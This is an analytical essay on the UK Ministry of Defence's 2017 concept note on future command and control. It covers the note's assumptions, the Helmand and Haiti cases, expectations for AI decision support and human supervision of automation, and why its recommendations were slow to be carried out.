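# The UK Ministry of Defence's 2017 Concept Note on the Future of Command and Control (JCN 2/17)

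## What is JCN 2/17, and what does it assume about future war?

Joint Concept Note 2/17 (JCN 2/17), *Future of Command and Control*, is a 2017 UK Ministry of Defence paper of about fifty pages on how British commanders should direct military operations up to 2035. Command and control (C2) means the people, structures, processes and technology that armed forces use to decide what to do, direct it and check the result. The Ministry's Development, Concepts and Doctrine Centre (DCDC) issued the note on the direction of the Chiefs of Staff.

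A joint concept note helps planners decide what to buy, whom to train and what to reorganise for possible future operations, while doctrine guides current ones. JCN 2/17 therefore offers trends and deductions instead of detailed solutions. DCDC intended it for capability staff, operational commanders and students at the Joint Services Command and Staff College. Its subject is the operational level, the layer between national strategy and the fighting of individual units, where commanders plan and run campaigns. The Ministry of Defence published the note on 8 September 2017 and withdrew it in September 2025, according to its web page *Future of Command and Control (JCN 2/17)* (2017).

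JCN 2/17 addresses a question that DCDC had helped to set two months earlier in JCN 1/17, the Ministry of Defence's *Future Force Concept* (2017). JCN 1/17 listed nine questions for anyone designing the armed forces of 2035, including how Defence could deliver "agile command and control" and so gain a decisive advantage in complex operations. The question assumed that operations would be complex and that agility was the remedy, which left DCDC to work out what agility would involve and how to achieve it.

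### What the terms mean

NATO defines command as an individual's authority to direct, coordinate and control military forces. Control is a commander's narrower authority over part of the activities of subordinate organisations, or of others outside the normal chain of command, and includes responsibility for implementing orders. Neither NATO nor the UK had an authoritative definition of "command and control" as a single term. Most nations merged the separate definitions, but the Ministry of Defence disliked the result because it encouraged rigid hierarchy and underplayed the need to work with people whom a commander cannot order.

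DCDC proposed its own definition of C2 capability as a "dynamic and adaptive socio-technical system configured to design and execute joint ...". Joint action is the coordinated use of military activities to influence what another party wants, understands and is able to do. A socio-technical system is one whose performance depends on people and technology together, so changing one without the other may achieve little. For example, a headquarters that installs a faster planning tool but keeps the old chain of approvals may finish its plans sooner without acting on them any sooner. DCDC also defined the purpose of C2, which is to give individuals and organisations a focus so that they can combine their resources towards an outcome. That definition does not include the words "commander", "authority" or "order". *Command and Control in the Future* (Black, Lucas and colleagues, 2024), a paper that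 the research institute RAND Europe prepared for DCDC, still used both definitions.

An "agile" force here is one that can change the way it commands quickly and easily, while an adaptable force can change but not necessarily with speed or ease. An agile force can still use a strict hierarchy, provided that it can leave the hierarchy when it needs to and return to it afterwards.

### The assumptions

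DCDC expected states to compete constantly without going to war. It expected rivals to keep a government uncertain about what is happening while probing for the point at which it will react, using cyberspace and public opinion as well as physical force. British permissions, authorisations and operational phases still rested on a twentieth-century idea of war as separate from peace. Step-by-step procedures for responding to a crisis suit one that begins and ends, but not constant competition.

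Competition below the threshold of war blurs the levels of warfare, because a small military move can have large political effects. DCDC therefore expected many tactical decisions to move up to the strategic level, under added pressure from round-the-clock news, closer legal scrutiny and the demands for accountability that followed the Iraq Inquiry. It also questioned the operational level itself, arguing that this level dated from industrial-age wars between states, meant little to civilian partners and created seams that made forces less effective. One possible replacement it suggested was "operational gearing", a term for the link between strategy and tactical action that does not imply a separate tier.

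JCN 2/17 assumes that the UK will seldom act alone and will work with allies, other government departments, host governments and aid organisations. The UK will not routinely command overseas operations at the higher levels, but it must remain able to do so. A British commander can direct assigned military units, but has to collaborate with most other partners if they want similar results, or persuade them to share the aim if they don't. Some partners will have simpler organisations and older systems, and British headquarters must remain able to work with them too.

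JCN 2/17 assumed that private firms would drive much of the important technology, including information technology and artificial intelligence, and that falling production costs would spread it to everybody. Defence's main difficulty would be finding people with the skill to recognise a useful advance and respond quickly. DCDC also warned against relying too much on technology. Opponents could disrupt satellites and attack computer networks, so British forces had to be able to operate without assured services from space and to practise offline methods routinely.

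Headquarters had also grown too large. On coalition operations, staffs had collected more data to reduce uncertainty and added people to deal with more nations. Both slowed analysis and decisions, and made headquarters expensive to move and hard to protect from a capable enemy. DCDC quoted the military writer Jim Storr, who argued that dividing a job among more people saves time but briefing them all takes time, and that command posts had passed the point where the briefing takes longer than the division saves. The alternative was a small forward headquarters that draws on staff and data elsewhere, but this makes it more dependent on the same contested networks.

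DCDC took most of these assumptions from its own trend studies and from JCN 1/17, and several sentences on technology and cyber attack are almost identical in the two notes. The claim about the growth of headquarters rests on recent experience. The claim that operations are becoming more complex, on which most of the argument depends, is harder to establish. Black and colleagues, who were sympathetic to the project, found that without robust measures, it was difficult to say whether complexity was increasing or only changing form.

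### From complex problems to dispersed decisions

The theory behind the argument is in an annex. There the Ministry of Defence adapted the Cynefin framework, which David Snowden and Mary Boone had presented to business readers in the *Harvard Business Review* in 2007. Leaders use it to sort problems by the relation between cause and effect, and each kind of problem calls for a different way of working:

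- In a simple problem the relation is obvious to everyone. Staff recognise the type and apply a standard procedure.
- In a complicated problem the relation exists but takes expertise to find. Staff analyse the options before acting, as in a formal military estimate.
- In a complex problem people can see what caused what only afterwards. Leaders try experiments that they can afford to see fail, watch the results and then respond.
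- In a chaotic problem the relation keeps shifting and no pattern holds. The leader acts first, to restore some order, and then looks for where it is holding.

A further category, disorder, covers situations where nobody can yet tell which of the others applies.

DCDC classed most operational-level problems as complex, though it gave no count of past operations to support this. British headquarters had designed their processes to plan, refine, execute and assess as efficiently as possible, often exhausting the commander and staff. That cycle suits complicated problems, but running it faster does not help when nobody can identify the right end state or course of action beforehand. DCDC therefore concluded that authority to act should sit close to the source of the complexity, with people who can try something, see what happens and adjust. The commander supplies intent, resources and limits,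 and gives up control of each move. This extends mission command, the established practice of telling subordinates what to achieve and leaving them to decide how.

Cynefin is advice about how to act on a problem, not who should act. A central commander can run experiments too, so the framework does not by itself justify dispersing decisions. DCDC also needed to show that people on the spot learn faster than the centre, and that their speed is worth more than the centre's wider view. Both are plausible for a patrol dealing with a village dispute. They are much less plausible for a patrol on a tense border, where one local decision might start an international crisis, and DCDC itself expected competition short of war to lead to such decisions being made at higher levels. Beyond general advice to fit the approach to the circumstances, DCDC did not resolve the conflict between delegating decisions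 because problems are complex and centralising them because of political risk.

### NATO's five approaches

DCDC took its vocabulary of "approaches" from a model by NATO researchers, who distinguish ways of commanding by three parameters: how widely a group spreads the right to decide, how freely its members interact and how widely information travels among them. JCN 2/17 describes five combinations of these parameters.

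Under conflicted C2, each organisation directs only its own people, with no common objective and no exchange of information. Under de-conflicted C2, they divide the province by area or task and communicate just enough to avoid interfering with one another. Under coordinated C2, they agree on some common intent, link their separate plans and pool a few outside resources. Under collaborative C2, they write a single shared plan and hand a considerable part of their decision rights to the group. Under edge C2, the most decentralised form, they all have easy access to information, interact continuously over a robust network and spread decision rights as widely as possible.

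A force that moves along this scale keeps its chain of command. SAS-065, an earlier NATO study, described the exchanges between peers as an addition to the vertical ones in a hierarchy. But the move makes the network more important, and enemies are expected to attack it. DCDC's answer was that subordinates with delegated authority can carry on when communications fail. This is a good argument for mission command but a weaker one for edge C2, which NATO defines by rich and continuous contact. A force that depended on such contact would need to have rehearsed a simpler way of working for when it was lost.

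DCDC declined to rank the approaches. It said that complex missions should generally tend towards edge C2, but that conflicted C2, despite its name, might be appropriate for a national nuclear firing chain. It did not explain why, but presumably a state wants very few people to hold the decision to fire, wants them to share little about it, and has no use for local initiative in carrying it out. The example is extreme, but it suggests that high stakes can justify narrow authority.

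### Helmand and Haiti

The main evidence for edge C2 comes from Task Force Helmand, the British-led force in southern Afghanistan, over six months in 2010-11. The Ministry of Defence took the case from a NATO study, SAS-085. The NATO researchers rated the mission's complexity as very high and judged that it required edge C2. The task force began close to conflicted C2 and moved to edge. Decision rights went from narrow to broad, and collaboration went from tightly constrained to unconstrained. At first, information travelled up and down the hierarchy, and senders chose what to pass on. Later it also moved sideways, and people could fetch what they needed.

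This account presents Helmand as a successful adaptation, but DCDC had used the same episode earlier in the note to illustrate failure. The official structure did not respond well enough to its surroundings, an informal network grew up beside it and coped effectively, and the formal one became increasingly irrelevant. Nobody had designed the transition. Helmand is therefore fair evidence that people under pressure will build the links their hierarchy lacks, and that a headquarters might do well to provide them from the start. It is weaker evidence that edge C2 wins campaigns, because DCDC reported how the task force's way of working changed but gave no measure of what the change achieved on the ground. Such a clear progression was also not typical. In an annex to SAS-085, NATO researchers noted that the earlier SAS-065 studies had found that mixed approaches were the norm and that the participants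 did not necessarily converge over time.

DCDC also included a case that weighs against its recommendation. In 2008 US Southern Command, the headquarters for American military activity in Central and South America and the Caribbean, abandoned the traditional staff structure of numbered branches (J1 for personnel, J2 for intelligence, J3 for operations, J4 for logistics and so on). It replaced them with six directorates, three of them built around missions (security and intelligence, stability, and partnering), to make it easier to work with civilian agencies. The new structure was close to the outcome-focused headquarters that DCDC was recommending. In January 2010 an earthquake struck Haiti, and the relief operation grew to more than 20,000 military personnel. Within the first week the commander went back to the numbered branches.

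*Defense Management* (2010), a report by the US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal bodies for Congress, found that the new structure had no division for planning future operations. The command's officials considered such a division necessary for guiding operations that last between a month and a year. Logistics was part of a general support directorate, and the command struggled to plan supply on the scale that Haiti needed. Its subordinate headquarters, including the task force in Haiti, had kept the traditional branches, so staff had trouble communicating with their counterparts. More than 500 reinforcements joined a staff of about 800, and many did not at first understand where they fitted in.

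Some of these problems came from poor preparation, which would have hurt any headquarters. The command had filled only about 85 per cent of its posts and had no plan for absorbing military reinforcements in a large emergency. The 2008 structure also wasn't edge C2, because it reorganised directorates rather than spreading decision rights. The case is stronger evidence against a related idea, that a headquarters should shape itself around its own problem. A standard structure lets newcomers start work and lets one headquarters find its counterpart in another. DCDC did acknowledge that earlier attempts to replace the numbered branches had failed. The first days after an earthquake may also be what Cynefin calls a chaotic problem, in which the leader's job is to impose some order. If so, the commander's quick return to a hierarchy was itself agile.

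DCDC left out one finding in the audit that supports its case. GAO reported that 40 people from seven agencies and four international organisations joined the command's planning and operations without difficulty, because the Partnering Directorate already knew them. The commander kept that directorate, along with the civilian deputy and the agency representatives in senior posts. Some officials worried that the restored structure would be useful only in a major crisis, once every four or five years. Black and colleagues later concluded that traditional approaches may remain useful for tasks that are not complex, and that several models of C2 would probably run in parallel. Southern Command had already adopted a version of this in 2010, when its new organisation chart used the traditional J1 to J8 structure, with Partnering as J9.

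## How did the note expect AI to change decisions and the human role?

DCDC expected AI to assist headquarters staff at first and eventually to do most of their work. The Ministry of Defence illustrated this with the Headquarters Maturity Model, a five-level scale from an unfinished 2017 paper for the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory. A headquarters can progress at several levels at once, but it needs some competence at the lower levels before it can operate at the higher ones.

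| Level | How the headquarters works | What happens when its networks suffer damage |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Functional | Staff do directed tasks to a set routine. A new commander, staff turnover or a change of mission easily disrupts them. | It may cease to function properly. |
| 2. Optimised | Staff understand the purpose of the operation and concentrate on tempo and precision. | Staff may recognise serious damage but struggle to limit its effects. |
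| 3. Unified | Staff share a clear purpose and can reorganise for a new mission without stopping. | Staff can make some adjustments. |
| 4. Adaptive | People and intelligent agents work in parallel to support the commander's decisions. | It adapts to changes in connections and performance. |
| 5. Agile | Advanced agents do most of the staff work under human supervision, and the headquarters learns in real time. | Software in the networks defends against all but the most sophisticated attacks. |

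The first three levels do not require AI. Level 4 introduces intelligent agents, meaning software that observes its surroundings and acts on them to pursue a goal. The agents process information faster than people can and give staff easy access to expert knowledge. They also retain what the headquarters has learned when officers move to new posts. The loss of this knowledge is one of the main weaknesses at Level 1.

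DCDC described Level 4 as "currently achievable" in 2017 but named no headquarters that had achieved it. The claim is much easier to defend if an agent can be any program that watches incoming reports and reroutes supplies than if agents must give expert advice on a whole campaign.

At Level 4 people and agents work side by side, but at Level 5, which DCDC called aspirational, the agents learn from experience and do most of the work while people supervise them. DCDC thought this might be essential where decisions have to follow one another very quickly, such as in cyberspace.

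### From advice to automatic decisions

DCDC also included four levels of analytics, adapted from material the research firm Gartner published in 2014. Each level answers a harder question than the last and leaves less for a person to work out. In an invented supply problem, descriptive analytics would answer "what happened?" by reporting that three convoys arrived late. Diagnostic analytics would answer "why did it happen?" by identifying a damaged bridge. Predictive analytics would answer "what will happen?" by forecasting that the brigade will run short of fuel on Thursday. Prescriptive analytics would answer "what should I do?" by recommending a longer road for the next convoy.

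With decision support, software might recommend a new route for a convoy, and a logistics officer chooses whether to follow it. Decision automation may use the same analysis, but the convoy receives its new route without the officer's approval.

In *Trust in AI*, a paper for the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank, Balis and O'Neill (2022) called the distinction a reassuring illusion. They asked whether a person who orders lethal action based on data that algorithms have mined, sifted and interpreted really exercises more agency than if a machine had acted alone. An officer who knows about the bridge only from the software has little basis for refusing its advice, but one who can telephone the engineers there still has a real choice. Human control therefore depends on who gathers and interprets the facts as well as who gives the final approval.

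### What machines, staff and commanders would do

DCDC expected machines to progress from supporting intelligence work to taking part in planning, decision-making and the execution of missions. Machine learning would generate possible courses of action and criticise them. Balis and O'Neill were more cautious about what AI could do. Armed forces fight only occasionally, which leaves little training data, and an opponent's intentions are hard to infer from any data. They expected AI to be more reliable on the location and supplies of a commander's own forces, which staff can check.

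DCDC said the first adopters of AI for decision support would gain a significant advantage over adversaries. Balis and O'Neill thought most armed forces were very unlikely to be first users, because commercial development moves too fast. Both could be right, since an army may adopt AI later than companies do and still be ahead of a rival army. But the lead might not last. Balis and O'Neill argued that once one side uses AI to decide faster, the other comes under pressure to do the same, and DCDC expected falling costs to spread the technology.

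Automated processing would also take over tedious and complicated work from headquarters staff. They could then concentrate on more valuable activities "if, indeed, they are required at all". DCDC openly suggested only here that AI might remove staff posts as well as assist staff.

Besides delegating more, commanders would be the first to authorise the use of intelligent agents and would develop the policy for commanding automated systems. They would therefore need to study and have experience of AI, much as they already know the strengths and weaknesses of their weapons.

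AI may not encourage delegation. Balis and O'Neill pointed out that it gives junior commanders information that only their seniors used to have, but it also gives seniors an unprecedented view of events at the front, which makes them more tempted to intervene. DCDC was relying on selection, training and a change of culture to overcome this.

### Law and public acceptance

DCDC said that anyone automating decisions would need to consider legal, moral and ethical factors, particularly where the result might be lethal. It then predicted that military uses would become less contentious as similar systems became common in everyday life. This forecast concerns public opinion and does not address whether the objections are sound. It is plausible for route planning or stock control, where civilian and military uses are similar.

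The idea that familiarity breeds trust is less plausible for decisions to kill. Balis and O'Neill agreed with the idea, but argued that people set higher standards for technology than for error-prone humans when lives are at stake. They cited the public's continued reluctance to accept self-driving cars. They also considered easy trust dangerous, because people are more inclined to accept expert opinion than to doubt it.

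DCDC expected legal uncertainty about automated C2 systems whose decisions lead to lethal force, which could include planning software as well as armed robots. It wanted the Ministry to review the legal and policy issues as the UK studied, developed, bought or adopted each technology. It thought domestic civil law would probably adapt to increasing automation, and noted that international law had already adapted to submarines, aeroplanes and cyber tools.

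DCDC also wanted the armed forces to take a full part in the legal and ethical debates, in case the outcome gave adversaries an advantage. It said Britain "must avoid restrictions being placed on our Armed Forces" that might not apply to its adversaries. Its main concern was non-state groups that could buy civilian technology and turn it into weapons. The military risk is real, but the principle is very broad. Armed groups can ignore almost any rule, so a government that accepted only the limits they would observe would accept very few. DCDC did not discuss which restrictions might still be worth accepting, for example to reassure allies or prevent accidents.

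### The warning about span of command

DCDC's most detailed argument about AI warned against assuming that automation will increase span of command, which is the number of units or systems that one commander can direct effectively. The assumption is natural because machines should understand and carry out instructions more consistently than units led by people, and so should need less monitoring and correction.

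DCDC warned that automation may replace one problem with a harder one. Automated systems usually have stricter limits than people and cope less well with situations they weren't designed for. When they reach those limits, they tend either to fail catastrophically or to detect the problem and hand it to "an insufficiently engaged human", typically at the most stressful point in an operation. DCDC therefore advised the Ministry to be less optimistic that automation would widen the span of command. Automated systems would need careful design, and rigorous testing in the most difficult situations, before they could safely take on this work.

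Quiet periods are a poor guide to how many systems a supervisor may have to take over in a crisis. Suppose, as an illustration and not an estimate for any real system, that one supervisor watches ten systems, each with an independent 5 per cent chance of handing over control in a given hour. The chance that none hands over is 0.95¹⁰, or 59.9 per cent, and the chance that exactly one does is 10 × 0.05 × 0.95⁹, or 31.5 per cent, so two or more hand over in about 9 per cent of hours. If a crisis raises the chance for each system to 40 per cent, two or more hand over in about 95 per cent of hours, with an average of four handovers an hour.

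It is unsafe to assume that the systems fail independently, because real systems often fail for the same reason, such as jamming, bad weather or a faulty software update. In the extreme case, a single cause disables all ten systems in 5 per cent of hours. Multiple handovers then happen in 5 per cent of hours instead of 9, but each time the supervisor receives ten problems at once.

### How many systems can one person supervise?

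A small, undated study, *Effectiveness of Human-Autonomy Teams in UAV Operations*, resembles the situation in the illustration. Researchers watched six people operate ScanEagle surveillance drones, and five of the six violated airspace rules when they managed more than one aircraft. The operators said they struggled to deal with two or more errors at once and to avoid tunnel vision while they handled a problem. They did not notice some errors at all.

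A much larger trial suggests the opposite. Adams, Hamell and Walker (2023), in *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?*, studied field exercises that the US defence research agency DARPA held at Army urban training sites, in which one commander supervised a swarm of about 100 robots. According to Mobility Engineering Technology's *One Person Can Supervise a Swarm of 100 Unmanned Autonomous Vehicles*, the commander's estimated workload often crossed the overload threshold, but only for a few minutes at a time, and the commander completed the missions.

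This is good evidence that automation can widen the span of command, and it counts against a strong reading of DCDC's warning. RUSI's *One Operator, Many Platforms*, a guest commentary, likewise presents one person controlling many drones as a way round the limits of human attention. But the benefit comes from changing the person's job. *GURU* (2026), a paper on automating critical engineering and operations, describes a move from continuous piloting to setting the mission's intent and constraints, authorising actions and handling exceptions. DCDC was worried about the exceptions. A few minutes of overload did not ruin an exercise, but might matter a great deal if an enemy caused the overload and attacked during it.

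Sudden changes in workload seem to matter as well as the number of machines. Hunt, Landowska and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload*, showed 34 people seven-second clips of simulated drone swarms. One drone vanished during each clip, and participants had to report its colour. Changes of two or four drones between clips had little consistent effect on accuracy. When the swarm grew by eight, participants were less accurate than with an unchanged swarm of the same final size. They were online volunteers doing a simple monitoring task, so the result is weak evidence of how many drones an officer could command. Hunt and colleagues thought it impractical to set a universal limit, and noted that too little work can also harm vigilance.

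Better design may keep supervisors more alert. *Human Situational Awareness and Workload during Heterogeneous Autonomous Vehicle Hazard Monitoring* (2026) describes maintaining awareness during rare hazards as a fundamental challenge for people who monitor autonomous vehicles. In its experiment, compared with visual cues alone, tactile cues improved people's awareness without adding to their workload.

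However, adding a person does not guarantee safety. Balis and O'Neill recount how a US Patriot air-defence system shot down a British Tornado. The operators then put people back into part of the decision process, but a Patriot later shot down another friendly aircraft.

### Do people reject bad advice?

A supervisor also has to notice when a machine's advice is wrong. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) reports the most relevant recent test, with a fairly encouraging result. It compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, with 702 members of the public from nine countries who were aged 25 or under and had attended university. Each person classified ten aircraft as friendly or hostile from the shape of the wings and tail, with seven or ten seconds for each. In most trials they then received advice from what they believed was an AI system or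 a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers randomised whether the advice was right.

In the easier trials with AI advice, where people could check the answer themselves, cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice 3.9 per cent of the time, compared with 9.0 per cent for the public. Those figures include trials in which the advice was correct. For trials with wrong advice only, Kahn and colleagues estimated rates of 8.3 per cent for cadets and 18.2 per cent for the public, after adjusting for differences such as practice scores. Cadets also paid more attention than the public to how well tested the adviser was. They changed their answers in 8.5 per cent of trials when told it had been tested extensively, and in 4.6 per cent when told testing was still under way.

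Kahn and colleagues also reported that cadets failed to follow correct advice in about 44 per cent of trials, and members of the public in about 45 per cent. They acknowledged that someone may keep an answer because they are confident in it, not because they distrust the advice. The figures may also include people whose first answer already agreed with the machine, because the number of trials is close to the total for all the easier trials with AI advice.

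An earlier pair of experiments produced a much worse result. Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, gave 135 and then 423 civilians a simulated drone-strike task. Participants saw eight images in quick succession, each marked as enemies or civilians. One image then reappeared without its mark, and they had to remember which it was. A robot gave its opinion, which they did not know was random. When it disagreed with them, they reversed their identification in 58 per cent of cases in the first experiment and 67 per cent in the second. Accuracy fell from 72 to 54 per cent in the first and from 65 to 41 per cent in the second.

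The cadets' training may explain some of the difference, but the untrained public in the aircraft study were also much less easily misled than the participants in the drone-strike study. The two measures are not strictly comparable, but the gap suggests that the task matters at least as much as the person. People could check the aircraft's visible features against a guide, whereas the mark on the drone image had gone.

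If most problems at operational headquarters are complex ones whose causes become clear only afterwards, an officer who receives a recommended campaign plan has little to check it against when deciding whether to accept it.

Having the machine explain its advice has had mixed results as a remedy. In *Adaptable Automation Transparency* (2025), a study by Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues with Australian defence scientists, students chose between uncrewed vehicles for a series of missions, helped by an adviser that was right 80 per cent of the time. In the first experiment, with 73 students, a fuller explanation raised acceptance of correct advice from 88 to 92 per cent, but it also made the students more inclined to agree in general, and they became no better at rejecting wrong advice. However, the researchers' combined analysis of their work with this task found that fuller explanations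 do improve accuracy. In a similar task, Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues found in *Deciphering Automation Transparency* that recommendations themselves made people's decisions both faster and more accurate.

None of these advice experiments reproduces the situation that worried DCDC, in which someone who has had little to do for hours must suddenly take over. The aircraft study could not measure whether people fail to act when the machine gives no warning, because participants never had the chance to make that mistake.

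### Supervision and speed

Level 5 of the maturity model depends on the kind of supervision that DCDC doubted. If agents do most of the staff work, people lose the routine contact with detail that might have kept them engaged. More reliable agents could make this worse. Kahn and colleagues cite a review which found that people made more over-reliance errors with consistently accurate automation than with automation whose accuracy varied. DCDC did not connect its vision of Level 5 with its warning about span of command.

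The conflict is more serious when people have less time to step in. Staff may have hours to repair a logistics plan if an agent stops halfway through it, but a supervisor may have only seconds if an agent stops while defending a network. DCDC used cyberspace as its example of where Level 5 might be essential, and human supervision is also likely to be weakest there.

DCDC was also inconsistent about speed. It held that fast planning cycles do not suit complex problems, but it expected algorithms to give an advantage in "high-tempo decision support", asked for a C2 model capable of rapid decision-making, and welcomed analytical systems that would support decisions at speed. It also hoped automation would improve tempo and help manage battles in near real time.

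Some of this is easy to reconcile. Missile defence and cyber defence need quick reactions whatever the wider campaign is like. Speed can also help with a complex problem if it shortens the wait between trying something and learning the result. The maturity model partly fits this view, because tempo and precision are the focus of Level 2, while innovation and adaptation come only at higher levels.

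Software could cut the time needed to write a campaign plan from a week to an hour, but the commander might still have to wait a month to learn how a local population or a rival government responded. DCDC did not say which decisions AI should speed up and which it should not.

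## What did the note recommend, and was it carried out?

DCDC's central recommendation was that Britain develop C2 as "a capability in its own right". In defence planning, a capability is the means to do a particular job, including trained people, organisation and doctrine as well as equipment.

DCDC wanted a single programme to develop the people, structures, processes and technology of C2 together. Nobody was managing C2 this way. According to the Ministry of Defence, C2 cut across budgets and delivery organisations, and the many groups with a stake in it often wanted different things. Defence was therefore carrying significant risks that it often had not quantified.

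### The four main measures

DCDC asked Defence to establish:

- a senior champion who would own C2 across Defence, direct its development and understand the risks
- a learning and development centre, which would collect lessons from military and civilian organisations, teach them to headquarters staff and perhaps turn them into rules of thumb for intelligent agents
- instruments built into operational headquarters to record automatically how they were working
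- a "federated" experimentation environment, meaning linked facilities where staff could try out new technology and new ways of working.

An agile headquarters has to know when to change how it commands, what to change to and how to switch safely. DCDC recognised that every change has drawbacks, so a headquarters also needs evidence that the change is worth making. Suppose the instruments show that requests for air support wait six hours for approval. Staff could test letting a more junior officer approve them. If that worked, the learning centre could teach the new method and the champion could press for new rules.

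DCDC did not say which post-holder should be the champion, when the centre should open or what the measures would cost. Such omissions are normal in a concept note, but they meant that no particular person was accountable if the measures were not carried out.

### Training, careers and fallback modes

The lesser recommendations were more specific. DCDC wanted offline modes, the ability to operate without satellites, and specialists who could quickly reconfigure a damaged network.

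JCN 2/17 stated that experience, authority, training and skills mattered more than rank and age in higher command. It recommended analysing careers that would let people enter from outside, go on secondment or work flexibly. It also recommended that Defence supplement annual appraisals with a formal, unbiased assessment, possibly using data analysis.

Training had often lagged behind other parts of C2. DCDC wanted commanders to be free to fail in wargames, where assessors would judge their agility rather than how closely they followed a process. Wargames can be simple and cheap, but DCDC also wanted simulations that would show how enemies and refugees would react, and eventually include hostile AI.

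DCDC asked only for further study of automated decision support and its legal and ethical implications, even though it expected the first adopters to gain a significant advantage.

### Why little had changed by 2024

*The Concept of C2 as a Capability*, a 2024 paper by Peter Houghton, Vickers and two colleagues, reported that people had accepted the idea but that initiatives to carry it out were "slow to appear". Houghton worked at the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl), and the other three were officers at DCDC, which had made the recommendations.

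Houghton and colleagues traced much of the trouble to a habit of confusing capability with equipment. At a workshop during a 1997 review of procurement, participants asked the Chief of Defence Procurement who would make sure that all the changes needed for a new capability were made. The Chief replied that the procurement organisation was responsible only for delivering equipment, which was a fair account of its remit but didn't answer the question. Official descriptions of capability later broadened, and by 2020 the National Audit Office was explaining that a tank also needs a trained crew, communications and maintenance. But Houghton and colleagues could still find no authoritative definition that required Defence to treat a capability as a whole.

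Responsibility was also divided, because different parts of Defence control the elements that make up a capability. The Ministry calls these elements "defence lines of development", and they include training, equipment, personnel, information, doctrine, organisation, infrastructure and logistics. The Ministry created an organisation for command, control, computers and communications, but it concentrated on computers and communications. Defence therefore never had to decide who was responsible for command and control.

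The UK Ministry of Defence's *The Defence Capability Framework* (2022) fits this account. It made C2, communications and computers a single development priority, and its chapter on developing military capability was subtitled "shaping the Equipment Plan". Headings are weak evidence, but these suggest that the old habit persisted five years after JCN 2/17.

The procurement cycle made matters worse. Defence traditionally takes a project through concept, assessment, demonstration, manufacture, service and disposal. This works when engineers can write down stable requirements at the start, but it doesn't suit command and control, because people change how they work once they have a new system, and nobody can fully predict the result. No requirements document would have included the informal network in Helmand, for example.

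Houghton and colleagues wanted developers to make a change, watch its effect on people and on the whole headquarters, and adjust it. The Ministry's 2024 procurement model favours delivering a basic version quickly and improving it in use. Houghton and colleagues welcomed this, but noted that the model's main aim seemed to be faster delivery of technology. Adding technology quickly could make C2 worse if nobody studied how staff were coping with it.

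Finally, only someone very senior had authority over all the lines of development, and anyone that senior has too many other duties to manage one capability.

This diagnosis is plausible, but it is based on policy documents and insiders' experience, not on a review of individual C2 programmes. Houghton and colleagues also acknowledged that people may never have agreed on what "C2 as a capability" meant. If so, DCDC is partly to blame, because it did not explain how to put the idea into practice.

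RAND Europe's papers of the same year support the general finding. Black and colleagues described the existing approach to C2 as "a set of mostly uncoordinated individual activities". They added that armed forces may change more slowly than other organisations because they are hierarchical, have a low tolerance for risk and have tended to promote people who provide stability and certainty. Rapid change often follows a shock, such as a major war. However, the papers are not independent confirmation, because DCDC commissioned them and RAND Europe thanked the conference paper's four authors for their help.

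The RAND series also gives evidence on two specific recommendations. Black and colleagues found that career paths still did not necessarily encourage, or even allow, people to develop specialist skills. They cited the 2023 Haythornthwaite Review, which had recommended careers based on skills, though RAND Europe had worked on that review. They also argued that Defence needed measures of good C2 before it could judge which systems to keep. Instrumented headquarters could have supplied some of those measures. Without such measures, it was harder to show that the other reforms were worth paying for.

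### One owner or several?

Houghton and colleagues agreed with DCDC that C2 needed a lead who was responsible and accountable for it. But they doubted that one authority would have the capacity or expertise to manage C2 everywhere, because air, land, maritime, space and cyber forces command differently and have different needs. They suggested a federated arrangement, in which several organisations would each manage their own part and coordinate with the others. They admitted that the members might have conflicting priorities and that every solution would have drawbacks.

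Black and colleagues stayed closer to the 2017 proposal. They called for an "empowered Senior Responsible Owner" with sufficient resources, and for incentives to hold people at lower levels to account.

The two positions are compatible if the owner sets common standards and settles disputes while each service develops its own methods. The power to settle disputes seems essential, because Defence already had many organisations looking after their own parts of C2, and a federation without that power might work in much the same way.

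### The 2025 successor

The UK Ministry of Defence replaced JCN 2/17 with Joint Capability Concept Note 1/25 (JCCN 1/25), *Developing Command and Control*. It published the new note on its website on 8 September 2025, exactly eight years after JCN 2/17.

The Ministry said the earlier ideas "remain valid but are insufficient". It also cut the planning horizon from 18 years to about five, because changes in technology and the operating environment over the next decade would probably invalidate its assumptions. A five-year horizon is sensible for choosing software but less helpful for reforming careers and military culture, since the main 2017 measures were still not in place after eight years.

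JCCN 1/25 requires C2 to be integrated, networked, adaptable, resilient and "artificial intelligence-enabled". JCN 2/17 had treated AI as one of several promising technologies. However, JCCN 1/25 also says that not every part of C2 should use AI, and lists cost, energy demand, technical failure and the risk of deception among AI's limitations.

Networking includes a Digital Targeting Web to link sensors, decision-makers and weapons. In RUSI's *The UK's Digital Targeting Web* (2026), Noah Sylvia argues that the web will succeed only if Defence aligns organisations, technology and trust. DCDC drew much the same lesson about C2 in 2017.

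The Ministry gave three examples of how AI might help headquarters staff, based on Dstl research which suggested that such tools were plausible.

One proposed software tool would help staff understand other actors by analysing their culture, relationships and past behaviour, then predicting how they might respond to a particular issue. The Ministry considered current assessments very subjective. But an opponent's intentions are hard to infer from data, as Balis and O'Neill had warned, so the software's predictions might only look more objective.

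Another would help with operational design by proposing "decisive conditions", which a force must bring about to reach its end state. The software would combine the mission's aims with planning assumptions and intelligence. This could save a great deal of work on complicated problems. However, DCDC had argued in 2017 that for complex problems nobody can identify the right end state in advance. An AI system that has to work towards one may produce a detailed plan for the wrong goal.

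In the last example, "argumentation", software would check the staff's reasoning. It would transcribe planning discussions, record the reasons for each decision, point out inconsistencies and bring up relevant law and policy. It could interject during discussions. This seems the most promising of the three examples, because officers can check for themselves any contradiction it reports. The software would also record part of how a headquarters works, as the instruments proposed in 2017 would have done.

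### The ADAPT model

JCCN 1/25 proposes a cycle called ADAPT to help commanders choose how to command:

- Assess: gather data from headquarters, forces and partners, and use AI to analyse it.
- Diagnose: decide what kind of situation this is and how closely the force needs to work with its partners.
- Approach: choose a way of commanding that suits both.
- Project: allocate resources and carry out coordinated activities.
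- Tune: watch the results, adjust the plan or the way of commanding, and begin again.

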